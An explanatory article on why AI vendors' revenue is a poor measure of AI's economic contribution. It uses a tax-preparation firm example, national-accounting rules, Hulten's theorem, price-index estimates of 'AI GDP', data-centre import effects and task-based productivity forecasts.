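# Measuring AI's economic contribution by its users' productivity rather than its vendors' revenue

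## What vendor revenue records and what it leaves out

*Vendor revenue* is what customers pay companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for access to artificial intelligence (AI) models, by subscription or by metered use. *Downstream output*, which some writers call secondary output, is the additional or better goods and services that those customers, both firms and households, produce because they use AI. Vendor revenue is easier to find, although the big cloud companies do not separate their AI sales from the rest of their business, as Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Nobody's accounts list downstream output separately. If a bank uses a chatbot to answer more customers, its accounts show more business but not how much of it came from AI.

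Vendors' revenue and users' productivity gains need not move together. A firm can pay for a tool that its staff never open, and a free chatbot can save its user an afternoon of work. Measuring the difference takes some national accounting, the rules statistical agencies use to add up what a country produces. These rules are easiest to follow using a single firm as an example.

### One firm and its subscriptions

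Suppose a firm of 100 people prepares tax returns for households. Each person works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, for a total of 192,000 hours. At $50 an hour in pay and benefits, their labor costs the firm $9.6 million. The firm sells 50,000 returns at $300 each, for $15 million, and spends $3 million on rent, electricity and other supplies.

Suppose a company buys AI subscriptions for 100 workers at $30 a month each, so the vendor earns $36,000 a year. If each worker saves one hour a week, the company saves 4,800 hours over a 48-week working year. At $50 an hour, that time is worth about $240,000, nearly seven times the vendor's revenue.

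A firm's *value added* is its sales minus its *intermediate inputs*, the things it buys from other firms and uses up in production. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a baker's value added is the price of a cake minus the cost of the eggs and other ingredients. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across all industries. Adding up sales instead would count the eggs twice, once when the farmer sells them and again in the price of the cake. GDP also equals consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. It can be measured from incomes too, because BEA also defines value added as the sum of pay, taxes on production (less subsidies) and gross operating surplus, which is roughly profit before depreciation. The tax firm's value added of $12 million consists of $9.6 million of pay and, leaving taxes aside, $2.4 million of operating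 surplus.

A firm's monthly AI subscription is an intermediate input, like its electricity. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The software company's value added is $75, the AI provider's is $25, and GDP rises by $100, the price of the program. Adding the provider's $25 to that total would count it twice.

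The tax firm's subscriptions work the same way. They raise its intermediate inputs from $3,000,000 to $3,036,000, so if its sales stay the same, its value added falls by $36,000. The vendor's sales rise by the same amount. Part of that money goes to the vendor's own suppliers, such as the cloud company whose servers run the model, but if all of these companies are domestic, their combined value added rises by $36,000 and GDP does not change. If the vendor were foreign, the tax firm's country would lose $36,000 of GDP and the vendor's country would gain it.

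Vendor revenue also has a double-counting problem. If the AI vendor pays $20,000 of its $36,000 to the cloud company, the two sellers together report $56,000 of AI revenue, although the tax firm spent only $36,000.

Whether an AI purchase adds to GDP directly depends on who buys it and how long it will be used. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that a personal ChatGPT subscription does, because it counts as household consumption, while a company's subscription for its employees does not. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telephone company pays $100 for a customer-service application with AI built in. Because the company will use the application for years, statisticians class the $100 as investment, and it enters GDP in full.

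### Prices, productivity and surplus

A firm's sales revenue can grow because it makes more or because it charges more. The Dallas Fed's *Deflating nominal values to real values* explains that separating the two requires the revenue figures and a suitable price index, which economists call a *deflator* when it is used this way. If the tax firm's sales rise by 4% and the price of a return has also risen by 4%, real output has not changed.

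The deflator should also account for quality. *Quality Adjustment in the Producer Price Index*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes the index as a constant-quality measure. When a product changes, the agency tries to remove the part of any price change that is due to the change in the product and keep only "pure" price change. A better product at the same price should therefore count as a price cut, and so as more real output.

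*Labour productivity* is real output per hour worked. It can rise just because workers have more equipment, so to measure how well a firm uses its inputs, economists also calculate *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital together. BLS's *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* gives the example of three companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator that costs as much as eight employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their total factor productivity is equal because their combined inputs cost the same. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so his total factor productivity is 50% higher than Bob's.

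The two measures fit together in a formula that BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook derives from the work of the economist Robert Solow:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's cost share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's cost share × improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce)

The middle term is *capital deepening*. Statisticians don't observe total factor productivity directly but calculate it as what remains after they have measured everything else. New technology, better management and economies of scale can all raise it, so a rise in total factor productivity is not by itself evidence of AI's effect.

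*Consumer surplus* is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. If the vendor gives the chatbot away, the surplus is the whole $50. GDP includes the $20 but not the surplus. It does include a firm's gain from a cheap tool, because that gain reaches the firm as profit, which is part of value added.

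### What becomes of the saved hour

The vendor earns $36,000 whatever the tax firm does with its 4,800 hours, but the effect on GDP and productivity depends on how the firm uses them. This example assumes that the vendor and its suppliers are domestic and that serving 100 more users takes nothing away from its other customers.

The firm may instead use the hours to sell more. Suppose that, after allowing for the time it takes to find new clients, the hours yield another 800 returns at $300 each, or $240,000 of extra sales. GDP rises by $240,000, of which $204,000 is the firm's added value after paying for the subscriptions and $36,000 is added by the vendor and its suppliers. The firm's labour productivity rises by 1.7%. New clients gain whatever a return is worth to them above $300. This assumes the new clients would otherwise have done their own taxes. If they came from a rival, the rival's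 loss would cancel the gain in GDP, although the firm's own accounts would look the same.

The firm may instead pay for fewer hours and prepare the same 50,000 returns. Pay falls by $240,000, operating surplus rises by $204,000, and value added falls by the $36,000 that now goes to the vendor. GDP does not change until the people who lost those hours find other work. Labour productivity rises by 2.3%, more than it did when the firm was growing, because there is more office space and equipment for each remaining hour of work (capital deepening). Total factor productivity rises by about 1.7% in both cases. Clients gain nothing unless the firm lowers its price. If it passed on its whole saving, about $4 a return, they would gain $204,000 a year in surplus, and a good deflator would account for the price cut, leaving real output unchanged.

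If a public tax office made the same cut in hours, however, its measured output would fall along with the hours, because statisticians estimate government output mainly from what governments pay their workers. BLS leaves general government out of its main productivity figures for this reason.

The staff may also use the hour to do the work better, with fewer mistakes and clearer advice, while the price stays at $300. The deflator should then fall and real output should rise, but often this doesn't happen. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for reforming US statistics, argues that deflators for software and other intangible products are often too coarse or too slow to reflect better quality, for instance when a vendor adds AI features to a program without changing its price. If the same happens with tax returns, GDP stays flat and the firm's measured labour productivity falls by 0.3%, because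 its costs have risen but its sales have not. The clients get all of the benefit as consumer surplus.

Workers may instead spend the saved hour on longer breaks and a slower afternoon. BLS counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, so the firm's recorded hours do not change. Its sales do not change either, and its measured productivity again falls by 0.3%. The easier week may matter a good deal to the workers, but GDP does not count it.

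| What happens to the hour | Vendor revenue | GDP | Firm's labour productivity | Firm's total factor productivity | Clients' consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sells more | $36,000 | Up $240,000 | Up 1.7% | Up 1.7% | Up for new clients |
| It pays for fewer hours | $36,000 | No change | Up 2.3% | Up 1.7% | No change unless the price falls |
| The work improves, the price does not change, and the deflator misses it | $36,000 | No change | Down 0.3% | Down 0.3% | Up |
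| The hour goes to slack | $36,000 | No change | Down 0.3% | Down 0.3% | No change |

In every column except the last, a firm whose work has improved looks the same as one that has wasted its money. The difficulty is greatest in services, where much of the work that AI can help with takes place. Statisticians also often infer the output of services from revenue, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026).

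### Building, selling and using AI

Public discussion of AI and growth often runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

The claim that building data centres adds to GDP concerns investment. A company that builds a $100 million data centre adds $100 million to investment in the national accounts, but if $60 million of that went on imported servers, statisticians subtract the $60 million as imports and GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction matters a lot in the United States because other countries make most of the hardware. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), computer and software investment added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted. A data centre counts in the year it is built, even if it then stands empty. Arora (2026), the director of BEA, reports that growth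 in the capital of the information industry was among the top contributors to US growth between 2021 and 2024. That is good evidence about construction, but it doesn't measure what the industry's customers produced with the new capacity.

Selling AI adds to GDP directly when the buyer is a household, a government or a foreigner, or when a company buys computing power for research, which the accounts treat as investment. A sale to the tax firm adds nothing by itself. The direct contribution of vendor revenue to GDP therefore depends on how it divides between these two kinds of buyer, but Carpinelli and colleagues knew of no data on the split. They assumed that a large share goes to final users, since few firms outside the AI industry had made much progress in adopting AI, and estimated that sales from new AI data centres could add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had. If most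 customers are businesses, the estimate would be lower, and the effect of those sales on GDP would depend on what the businesses produce.

The claim that using AI raises productivity is about its users, so the evidence for it would lie in the value added of tax firms, hospitals and haulage companies. The accounts don't show how much of that value added comes from AI. In the example of the $25 code generator, Highfill and colleagues expect the software company's gain to show up in its operating surplus, but add that it is "not separately identifiable" there. The gains from using AI also tend to come later than those from building and selling it, because firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. A boom or slump in data-centre construction therefore doesn't show whether tax firms are preparing more returns.

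### Four ways to measure the effect

Researchers measure the effect of AI in four ways. One is to count what buyers and investors spend on it, which shows how large the AI industry is and what its customers will pay. US statistics have no product category for AI alone, as Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) note in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, so researchers have to assemble a total from other sources. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, arrive at about $250 billion of "AI GDP" in the United States for 2025. For the tax firm, the spending approach gives $36,000.

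Others add up the working time that AI saves to estimate how much labour the tools could free. For the tax firm, this comes to $240,000, whatever the firm does with those hours. A third group looks for AI's effects in firms' results and national statistics to find out how much more people have actually produced. By this measure, the tax firm's result could be anywhere from a $36,000 loss in value added to a $204,000 gain.

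The remaining approach estimates what AI is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. This includes the value of free services, which neither GDP nor the productivity accounts consistently include, according to BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*. The approach can also capture the better tax returns that the price index missed, as long as clients notice the improvement.

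## Counting what is spent on AI

The price a firm will pay for a tool is evidence of what the tool is worth to it. The tax firm will keep adding AI subscriptions as long as each new one saves or earns at least the $30 a month it costs, so the last one it buys is worth about $30 a month. Spending also has an advantage over most other evidence on AI, because a manager who overrates a tool loses money, unlike a worker who overrates it in a survey.

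### Why sales are a good first guess

A theorem gives researchers a way to get from one industry's sales to the whole economy. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, argued that the usual method of working out how much productivity contributes to growth misstates it, because some inputs, such as machines and materials, are themselves things the economy produces. When the firms that make those inputs become more efficient, the firms that buy them benefit too. Hulten's theorem allows for this by weighting each industry's productivity growth by its sales:

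growth in the economy's total factor productivity ≈ the sum, over all industries, of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in that industry's total factor productivity

A researcher who accepts the theorem can estimate AI's economic contribution from the vendors' sales and productivity growth, without finding out what hospitals or tax firms do with AI.

For example, suppose the tax firm's AI vendor finds a way to serve the same 100 users with 10% fewer servers, staff and kilowatt-hours, and competition forces it to cut its price by 10%. The firm's bill falls from $36,000 to $32,400. The $3,600 of resources the vendor no longer needs can be used to make something else, so GDP rises by $3,600, which is 10% of the vendor's sales.

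The firm might also buy two more subscriptions at the new price of $27 a month. It had turned those two down at $30, so they are worth less than $30 a month each. The gain on them is therefore at most $3 a month each, or $72 a year for both, which is small next to $3,600. The theorem can leave out such adjustments only because the price change was small. It also requires prices to equal the cost of making one more unit, as they would under strong competition.

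The weight is sales rather than value added because the vendor's 10% saving applies to everything it uses, including the computing it rents from a cloud company. For the same reason, the weights of all industries add up to more than 100% of GDP.

Applying the formula to AI requires its sales and the rate at which it is getting cheaper. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World*, estimate that worldwide sales of AI software and services were about $72 billion in 2025. Applications such as chatbots and coding assistants brought in $19 billion, developers' access to models $20 billion, tools for building AI systems $6.4 billion, and the AI part of cloud computing $27 billion. The estimate removes double counting between these layers and leaves out $180 billion of chips. AI's share of world GDP, which was roughly $117 trillion, was therefore about 0.06%.

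They also estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI capability fell by 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026. If the vendors' costs of labour, chips and power had stayed the same, that fall would reflect higher productivity. Multiplying 0.06% by 38.5% gives a gain of about 0.02% of world output a year, or $28 billion.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculated contribution is tiny mainly because AI's share of GDP is tiny, as a new product's share always is at first. In the year before a product goes on sale, its share is zero, so multiplying that share by any improvement gives zero. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that steam-engine production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP.

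They expect AI to make a difference sooner because they treat it as a new way of making software, and producing and delivering software already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies. With a weight of 4%, the same price fall would be worth about 1.5% of GDP a year, more than sixty times as much. But the rule needs a share and a price that describe the same product, and most software sold today has no AI in it and isn't getting 38.5% cheaper every year.

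The choice also affects whether AI is already visible in the statistics. In the 2025 paper, Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to making and using software, and take this as an early sign of AI. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the improvement probably reflects developments that predate generative AI. They also find, however, that AI model developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is close to its sales.

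A price fall of 38.5% is also too large for a formula that works only for small changes. When a price falls by 1%, a dollar buys about 1% more, so either figure gives about the same result. When a price falls by 38.5%, a dollar buys 63% more, and using the second figure instead of the first raises the estimated gain from 0.02% of world output to 0.04%. Other researchers, discussed below, put the fall at 94% a year. A dollar then buys about 16 times as much, and the formula gives 0.06% if it uses the fall in price or 1% if it uses the rise in what a dollar buys.

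The rule doesn't account for how an industry's share of spending changes as a shock gets larger. Electricity generation and Walmart each have US sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so a small improvement in either should have the same effect. But losing half of the country's electricity would do far more damage than losing half of Walmart, because electricity has few substitutes and its price and share of spending would rise sharply. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such changes almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

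When a product gets cheaper, its original share of spending can give too low or too high an estimate of the gain. The estimate will be too low if buyers spend a larger share of their money on AI as its price falls, as they have so far. It will be too high if AI is more like electricity and the rest of the work still needs people, buildings and permits. In that case, spending on AI will eventually shrink as a share of GDP, and each further price fall will add less. Baqaee and Farhi found a similar long-run effect in the US, where the growing share of slow-improving bottleneck industries took 20 percentage points off cumulative growth in total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014.

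Spending also leaves out the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The tax firm's last subscription may have been worth only $30 a month, but the average one saved $200 worth of time a month. Hulten's theorem gives the effect of a small improvement in a tool the firm already has, but not the value of having the tool at all.

One could try to correct for this with a standard ratio. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain as extra profit, but competition reduced that profit by around 20% a year while customers kept benefiting. If AI vendors' $72 billion of sales were also 2.2% of the total gains, those gains would be $3.3 trillion a year, or nearly 3% of world GDP.

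That calculation misuses the estimate. Nordhaus measured profits above the normal return on capital, whereas most of an AI vendor's revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff. The 2.2% is also an average across the whole economy and over the lifetime of innovations, some of which made no money for anyone, so it is a poor guide to one technology in one year. More fundamentally, Nordhaus started from productivity growth that statisticians had already measured and estimated how much of it firms had kept. AI's productivity gain is unknown, and calculating it from revenue assumes that it exists.

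### From electricity use to "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) started from electricity to reach their figure of about $250 billion for 2025, since a given set of chips does a predictable amount of computing for each unit of power. They did not add up vendors' sales, because AI activity is scattered across many industries and the companies disclose little.

One estimate of the value of AI computing in the US combines projections of data centres' electricity use with data on which chips they contain, how much power each type draws and how fast it runs. This gives the number of hours each type of chip ran, which is then multiplied by the hourly cost of renting that chip. For example, if each chip and its cooling use one kilowatt, 1,000 kilowatt-hours keep 1,000 chips running for an hour, and at $2 an hour that computing is worth $2,000. The estimated national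 total was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

These totals depend on several assumptions, including that each type of chip is priced at the lowest contract price found and that this price stays constant over time. A separate estimate based on chip sales supports their general size, although it covers the whole world and shows faster growth, with spending up 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

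Korinek and McKelvey then split the computing equally between *training* and research, which produce new models, and *inference*, which runs finished models to answer users. They based this split on anecdotal accounts because companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their computing.

To get from computing to GDP, they imagine that all of the country's AI data centres and laboratories sit on an island that trades with everyone else. The island's GDP is what it produces minus the electricity and labour it brings in. New models count as investment, as research already does. The chips add nothing to the island's GDP because it buys them from outside.

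| Part of "AI GDP" in the United States, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | +109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

The largest entry, $164 billion of AI services, is the value of the computing used for inference multiplied by 1.5, not the amount customers paid. Korinek and McKelvey based this markup on data about AI companies' profit margins. The result is more than twice the $72 billion of worldwide sales that Bontadini and colleagues count for the same year. One reason for the gap is that the method includes computing for people who pay nothing, which Korinek and McKelvey regard as an advantage. Another is that any error in the assumed half-and-half split carries over to the services figure.

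The $250 billion covers more than computing power, which is estimated at $219 billion on its own. Korinek and McKelvey write that most AI production is an intermediate input in the standard accounts, like the tax firm's subscriptions. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) misreads the $250 billion as the amount currently spent on AI computing power, and therefore as clearly part of GDP.

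#### The price index

Spending in dollars grew by about 145% in each of the last two years. The paper's much larger growth rates come from the price index. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey sorted models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. Vendors charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At a fixed level of performance, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier.

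Newer models also write longer answers, about 2.2 times as long each year on benchmark questions. Dividing the 35-fold annual gain by 2.2 leaves a 16-fold gain, equivalent to prices falling 94% a year. Spending on inference also grew 2.4-fold a year, so the real output of inference, by this measure, grew nearly 39-fold a year.

Training has its own deflator, which reflects the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. That amount falls by about two thirds each year, so the same computing does three times as much as it did a year earlier. Combining training and inference and subtracting the island's purchases gives growth in real AI GDP of about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. In their policy brief, Korinek and McKelvey name better algorithms as the largest cause of this growth, ahead of more data centres and better chips.

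When a model appears that is better than any before it, there is no earlier price to compare it with, so the index includes its tier only from the following month. That leaves out whatever customers gained from the tier's arrival. This is another case of the new-goods problem, and it makes the index understate the fall in prices.

The bigger doubts are about whether the index overstates AI's contribution. It puts AI GDP for 2025 at $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, more than the GDP of the United States. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap, and they would not have paid much for many of the uses they have added. The real growth rate is good evidence that a given test score has become dramatically cheaper to obtain, but it doesn't measure how much better off the buyers are.

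#### The four-point bound

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if the quality improvements had passed directly into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to real US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the bound is to the method. AI GDP was about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024, and multiplying that share by growth of 2,658% gives about 9 percentage points. At 2025 prices, however, 2024's AI output would have been worth only $9 billion, compared with $251 billion in 2025, an increase of about 0.8% of GDP. The Fisher index, which US statistical agencies use, takes a geometric average of the two approaches. This gives about 5 points, close to the published 4. When prices hardly change, the two approaches agree and the averaging doesn't matter, but here their results differ by a factor of more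 than ten.

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who studies GDP measurement, raises a different objection, that an input counts only if it improves the final product. A newer model may score higher on a mathematics test, but if the tax firm's returns were already correct, its clients get the same return as before. Similarly, a better oven doesn't improve a restaurant's food until the cook uses it to make better dishes.

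The objection undermines the price index's connection to GDP but not the index itself. Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They write that the relationship between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain and that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. They also say they do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figures materially. The 4 points are therefore a limit on how much could be missing, not an estimate of how much is.

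Their argument is about the future. People had only so many hours to use better chips and free websites, which limited how much GDP could miss. They argue that this limit weakens if AI can replace workers. The price of AI would then depend on the wages of the people it competes with and might stop falling, so growth in its capacity would show up in GDP much more directly. This is plausible, but the figures for 2023 to 2025 can't be used to test it, because they measure how much the island produced and not what its customers did with it.

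Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, one of the AI companies in question, and also holds posts at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute, a think tank. The paper discloses the Anthropic connection and states that Korinek did the work in the other two roles. Readers can check most of the assumptions themselves, and the most important ones, the markup and the use of benchmark scores to adjust prices, are visible in the paper.

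### AI's share of income and its rental price

Bontadini and colleagues look for signs that AI is spreading from the companies that make it to the companies that use it. They treat AI as a kind of capital, made up of software, data and computers, and propose tracking the share of income that AI capital earns and the price of using it for a given period.

The share of income matters because it shows how easily firms can replace labour with AI. Suppose the cost of using AI halves while wages stay the same. Firms will use more AI. If they use more than twice as much for each hour of work, they end up spending more on AI relative to wages, even though it is cheaper. If they use less than twice as much, its share shrinks. Economists describe the response by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, the percentage rise in the ratio of AI to labour when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. In the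 simplest model:

AI's income ÷ labour's income = a constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

With σ at 1.5, halving the rental price raises AI's income relative to labour's by about 41%. With σ at 0.5, the same price cut lowers AI's relative income by about 29%. A falling share of income could therefore mean that AI is failing to spread, or that it is spreading but becoming cheap faster than firms can find uses for it. Telling the two apart also requires knowing the price.

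The *rental price* is the cost of using a fixed amount of AI capability for a year. A firm that owns a machine pays this price indirectly: it gives up the return it could have earned on its money elsewhere, and the machine loses value as it wears out and as newer ones get cheaper. If a server costs $10,000, the firm could earn 5% elsewhere, wear takes 20% of the server's value in a year and the price of an equivalent new one falls by 30%, then a year's use costs about $5,500. A firm that subscribes to a model pays the rental price directly. If this price falls much faster than other prices, AI companies must be improving their productivity much faster than their customers are.

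To measure it, Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 leading models and left two unusual ones out of the trend. The average of the input and output price fell from $45 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $21 three years later, and the fitted trend was a decline of 24.5% a year. They then divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. This gives the 38.5% annual decline used above, with an error range of about 14% to 56%.

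The difference between the 38.5% decline and Korinek and McKelvey's 94% comes mostly from what each team tracked. Bontadini and colleagues track new top models, whose makers can charge high prices for being first, while Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest way to get a level of performance that used to be expensive. A firm that always wants the newest model sees something like the slower decline, and one that is satisfied with last year's quality sees something like the faster one. The capability score has no natural zero, so dividing by it wrongly treats a model that scores 150 as 15% more useful than one that scores 130.

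#### What the cloud does to both measures

Subscriptions distort both measures. If the tax firm bought a server and a model to run on it, statisticians would record an investment and count the equipment's income in the firm's value added. If the firm subscribes instead, it gets the same service, but the $36,000 is an intermediate input and the equipment belongs to a cloud company, so the statistics show the firm with no AI capital and no income from it.

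AI's share of income therefore looks too low in the industries that use it and too high in the industry that makes it. The two errors roughly cancel in the national total, so the total can stay stable even as AI spreads widely into other industries. If vendors can charge well above their costs, the errors no longer cancel, and capital's share of national income looks too high.

Researchers also overestimate AI's rental price when they calculate it from the accounts. They divide capital's income by the recorded capital stock, which for industries that use AI leaves out everything they rent. Official price indexes that miss improvements in quality also make AI look more expensive than it is. A researcher who corrected neither error would underestimate how far AI had spread.

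The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest revision of the international accounting rules, now treats a firm's long contract for dedicated cloud equipment as investment if the firm bears the operating risk. But pay-as-you-go access to models, the ordinary way of buying AI, is still an intermediate input.

Bontadini and colleagues measured the share of US income that went to computers, software and software research between 1987 and 2024. It rose sharply from 2017, but mostly inside the software industry and only modestly elsewhere. When they counted other industries' payments for cloud services as income from capital, the share outside the software industry rose noticeably. Their data did not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, such as storage and web hosting, so some of this correction has nothing to do with AI.

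They also estimated how firms respond to cheaper computers and software, using data from nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019. The elasticities were all below one. In a simulation where the price of this equipment fell by 10% a year, its share of costs reached zero within 30 years and labour's share rose. The data end before generative AI, and AI that does more of a job might replace labour more easily than office computers did. If the old pattern holds, though, AI's share of spending will eventually shrink even as people use more of it, and revenue will become a worse guide to its importance.

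### Data centres, imports and separate accounts

Most of the money in AI so far has gone into building capacity. Carpinelli and colleagues put large technology companies' capital spending at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*).

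In the first half of 2025, many commentators concluded that AI was keeping the US economy going. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand. This figure measures what Americans bought, and much of the equipment came from abroad. US companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make them, and firms in Mexico and Vietnam assemble many of the servers. Imports of computers and parts grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025.

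When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted these imports, technology investment's contribution to first-quarter growth fell from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The corrected figure was 0.6 in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, technology investment averaged around a fifth of GDP growth, which is large for a category that makes up about 4% of the economy but much less than the early commentary suggested. Household consumption contributed more in every quarter.

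The net figure may be somewhat too low. Statisticians can mistake servers for intermediate inputs, and the profit that a US company earns by designing a chip made abroad may not be fully counted as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore also added up the value added of the technology industries, which came to about 40% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That total includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI, and the two methods leave a wide range of estimates.

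The investment will pay off only if someone rents the capacity. Carpinelli and colleagues considered a modern rack of 72 chips, which costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling. Cloud companies list the annual rent for an equivalent rack at between $6.6 million and $10.1 million, and running costs are about $0.2 million, so the rack would earn back its cost within about a year. This assumes full use and rents close to the list price, but large customers usually negotiate.

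Because the standard accounts spread AI across many categories, several economists propose a *satellite account*, a separate set of tables that uses the methods of GDP to describe one part of the economy without changing GDP itself. BEA already publishes satellite accounts for outdoor recreation and the marine economy, among other subjects. The marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of computing and spending could become part of a satellite account for AI.

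In the method Highfill and colleagues describe, statisticians would choose the products that count as AI, estimate what share of each product category is AI, and then trace which industries produced it and how much value added and employment came with it. The second step is the hardest because the product tables have no category for AI, though they are detailed enough to list three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking.

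The available measures of AI spending are all partial. Nvidia's annual reports give only its own sales, and the more complete data on AI hardware and software come from a private firm that charges for them. Wage data can show how many data scientists the software industry employs, though many of them don't work on AI. A National Science Foundation survey found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research in 2019, but the foundation has not asked the question consistently since.

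Statisticians would also have to agree on what counts as AI spending. Highfill and colleagues say one could argue for including the construction of data centres, which would make the AI economy look much larger during a building boom and smaller afterwards. The revision that made research and development count as investment took decades, and adding new questions to government surveys would take many years. Until then, estimates of AI spending will depend mainly on private data and on assumptions such as the 1.5 markup.

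## Adding up the time that AI saves

Another way to measure AI's effect is to find out which tasks it speeds up and by how much, then add up the savings across the economy. This method needs no figures from vendors, and it counts the time saved by free chatbots as well as paid ones. Many forecasts of AI's effect on growth use it, and their results range from less than 0.1 to more than 2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

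### The task formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argued that as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, a forecaster needs to know only how much of the economy's work it affects and how much it saves there. In practice this takes four inputs:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI can do × share of those tasks where using it pays × labour cost it saves on them × labour's share of their total cost

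This is Hulten's theorem with tasks in place of industries. Each task's weight is its share of GDP, and its productivity growth is the fall in its cost. The first two inputs together give the share of the economy's work that AI changes, and the last two give the fall in the cost of that work.

Suppose AI can help with 40% of the tax firm's work, the staff use it for a quarter of that work, and it cuts the time they spend on that quarter by 25%. They save 2.5% of their hours, or one hour a week, as in the earlier example. Pay is 80% of the firm's value added, so the formula gives a gain of 2%, or $240,000. In the earlier example, total factor productivity rose by only 1.7% because the firm also paid $36,000 for its subscriptions. The formula leaves out that cost unless the researcher subtracts it from the saving.

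The formula also assumes that firms put the saved hours to productive use. It leaves out anything AI does besides speeding up existing tasks, such as helping researchers invent things.

Some forecasts give the gain in total factor productivity and others the gain in labour productivity. The gain in labour productivity is larger because firms also invest more when work becomes cheaper to do, and the extra capital raises output per hour further. In the simplest model, it equals the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. If labour earns 60% of income, a 0.6% gain in total factor productivity goes with a 1% gain in labour productivity.

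### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The inputs in the final version give 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Two months after the draft, Aghion and Bunel used different inputs in the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year.

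The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can change them. The last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, by GDP, that AI can do | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
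| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

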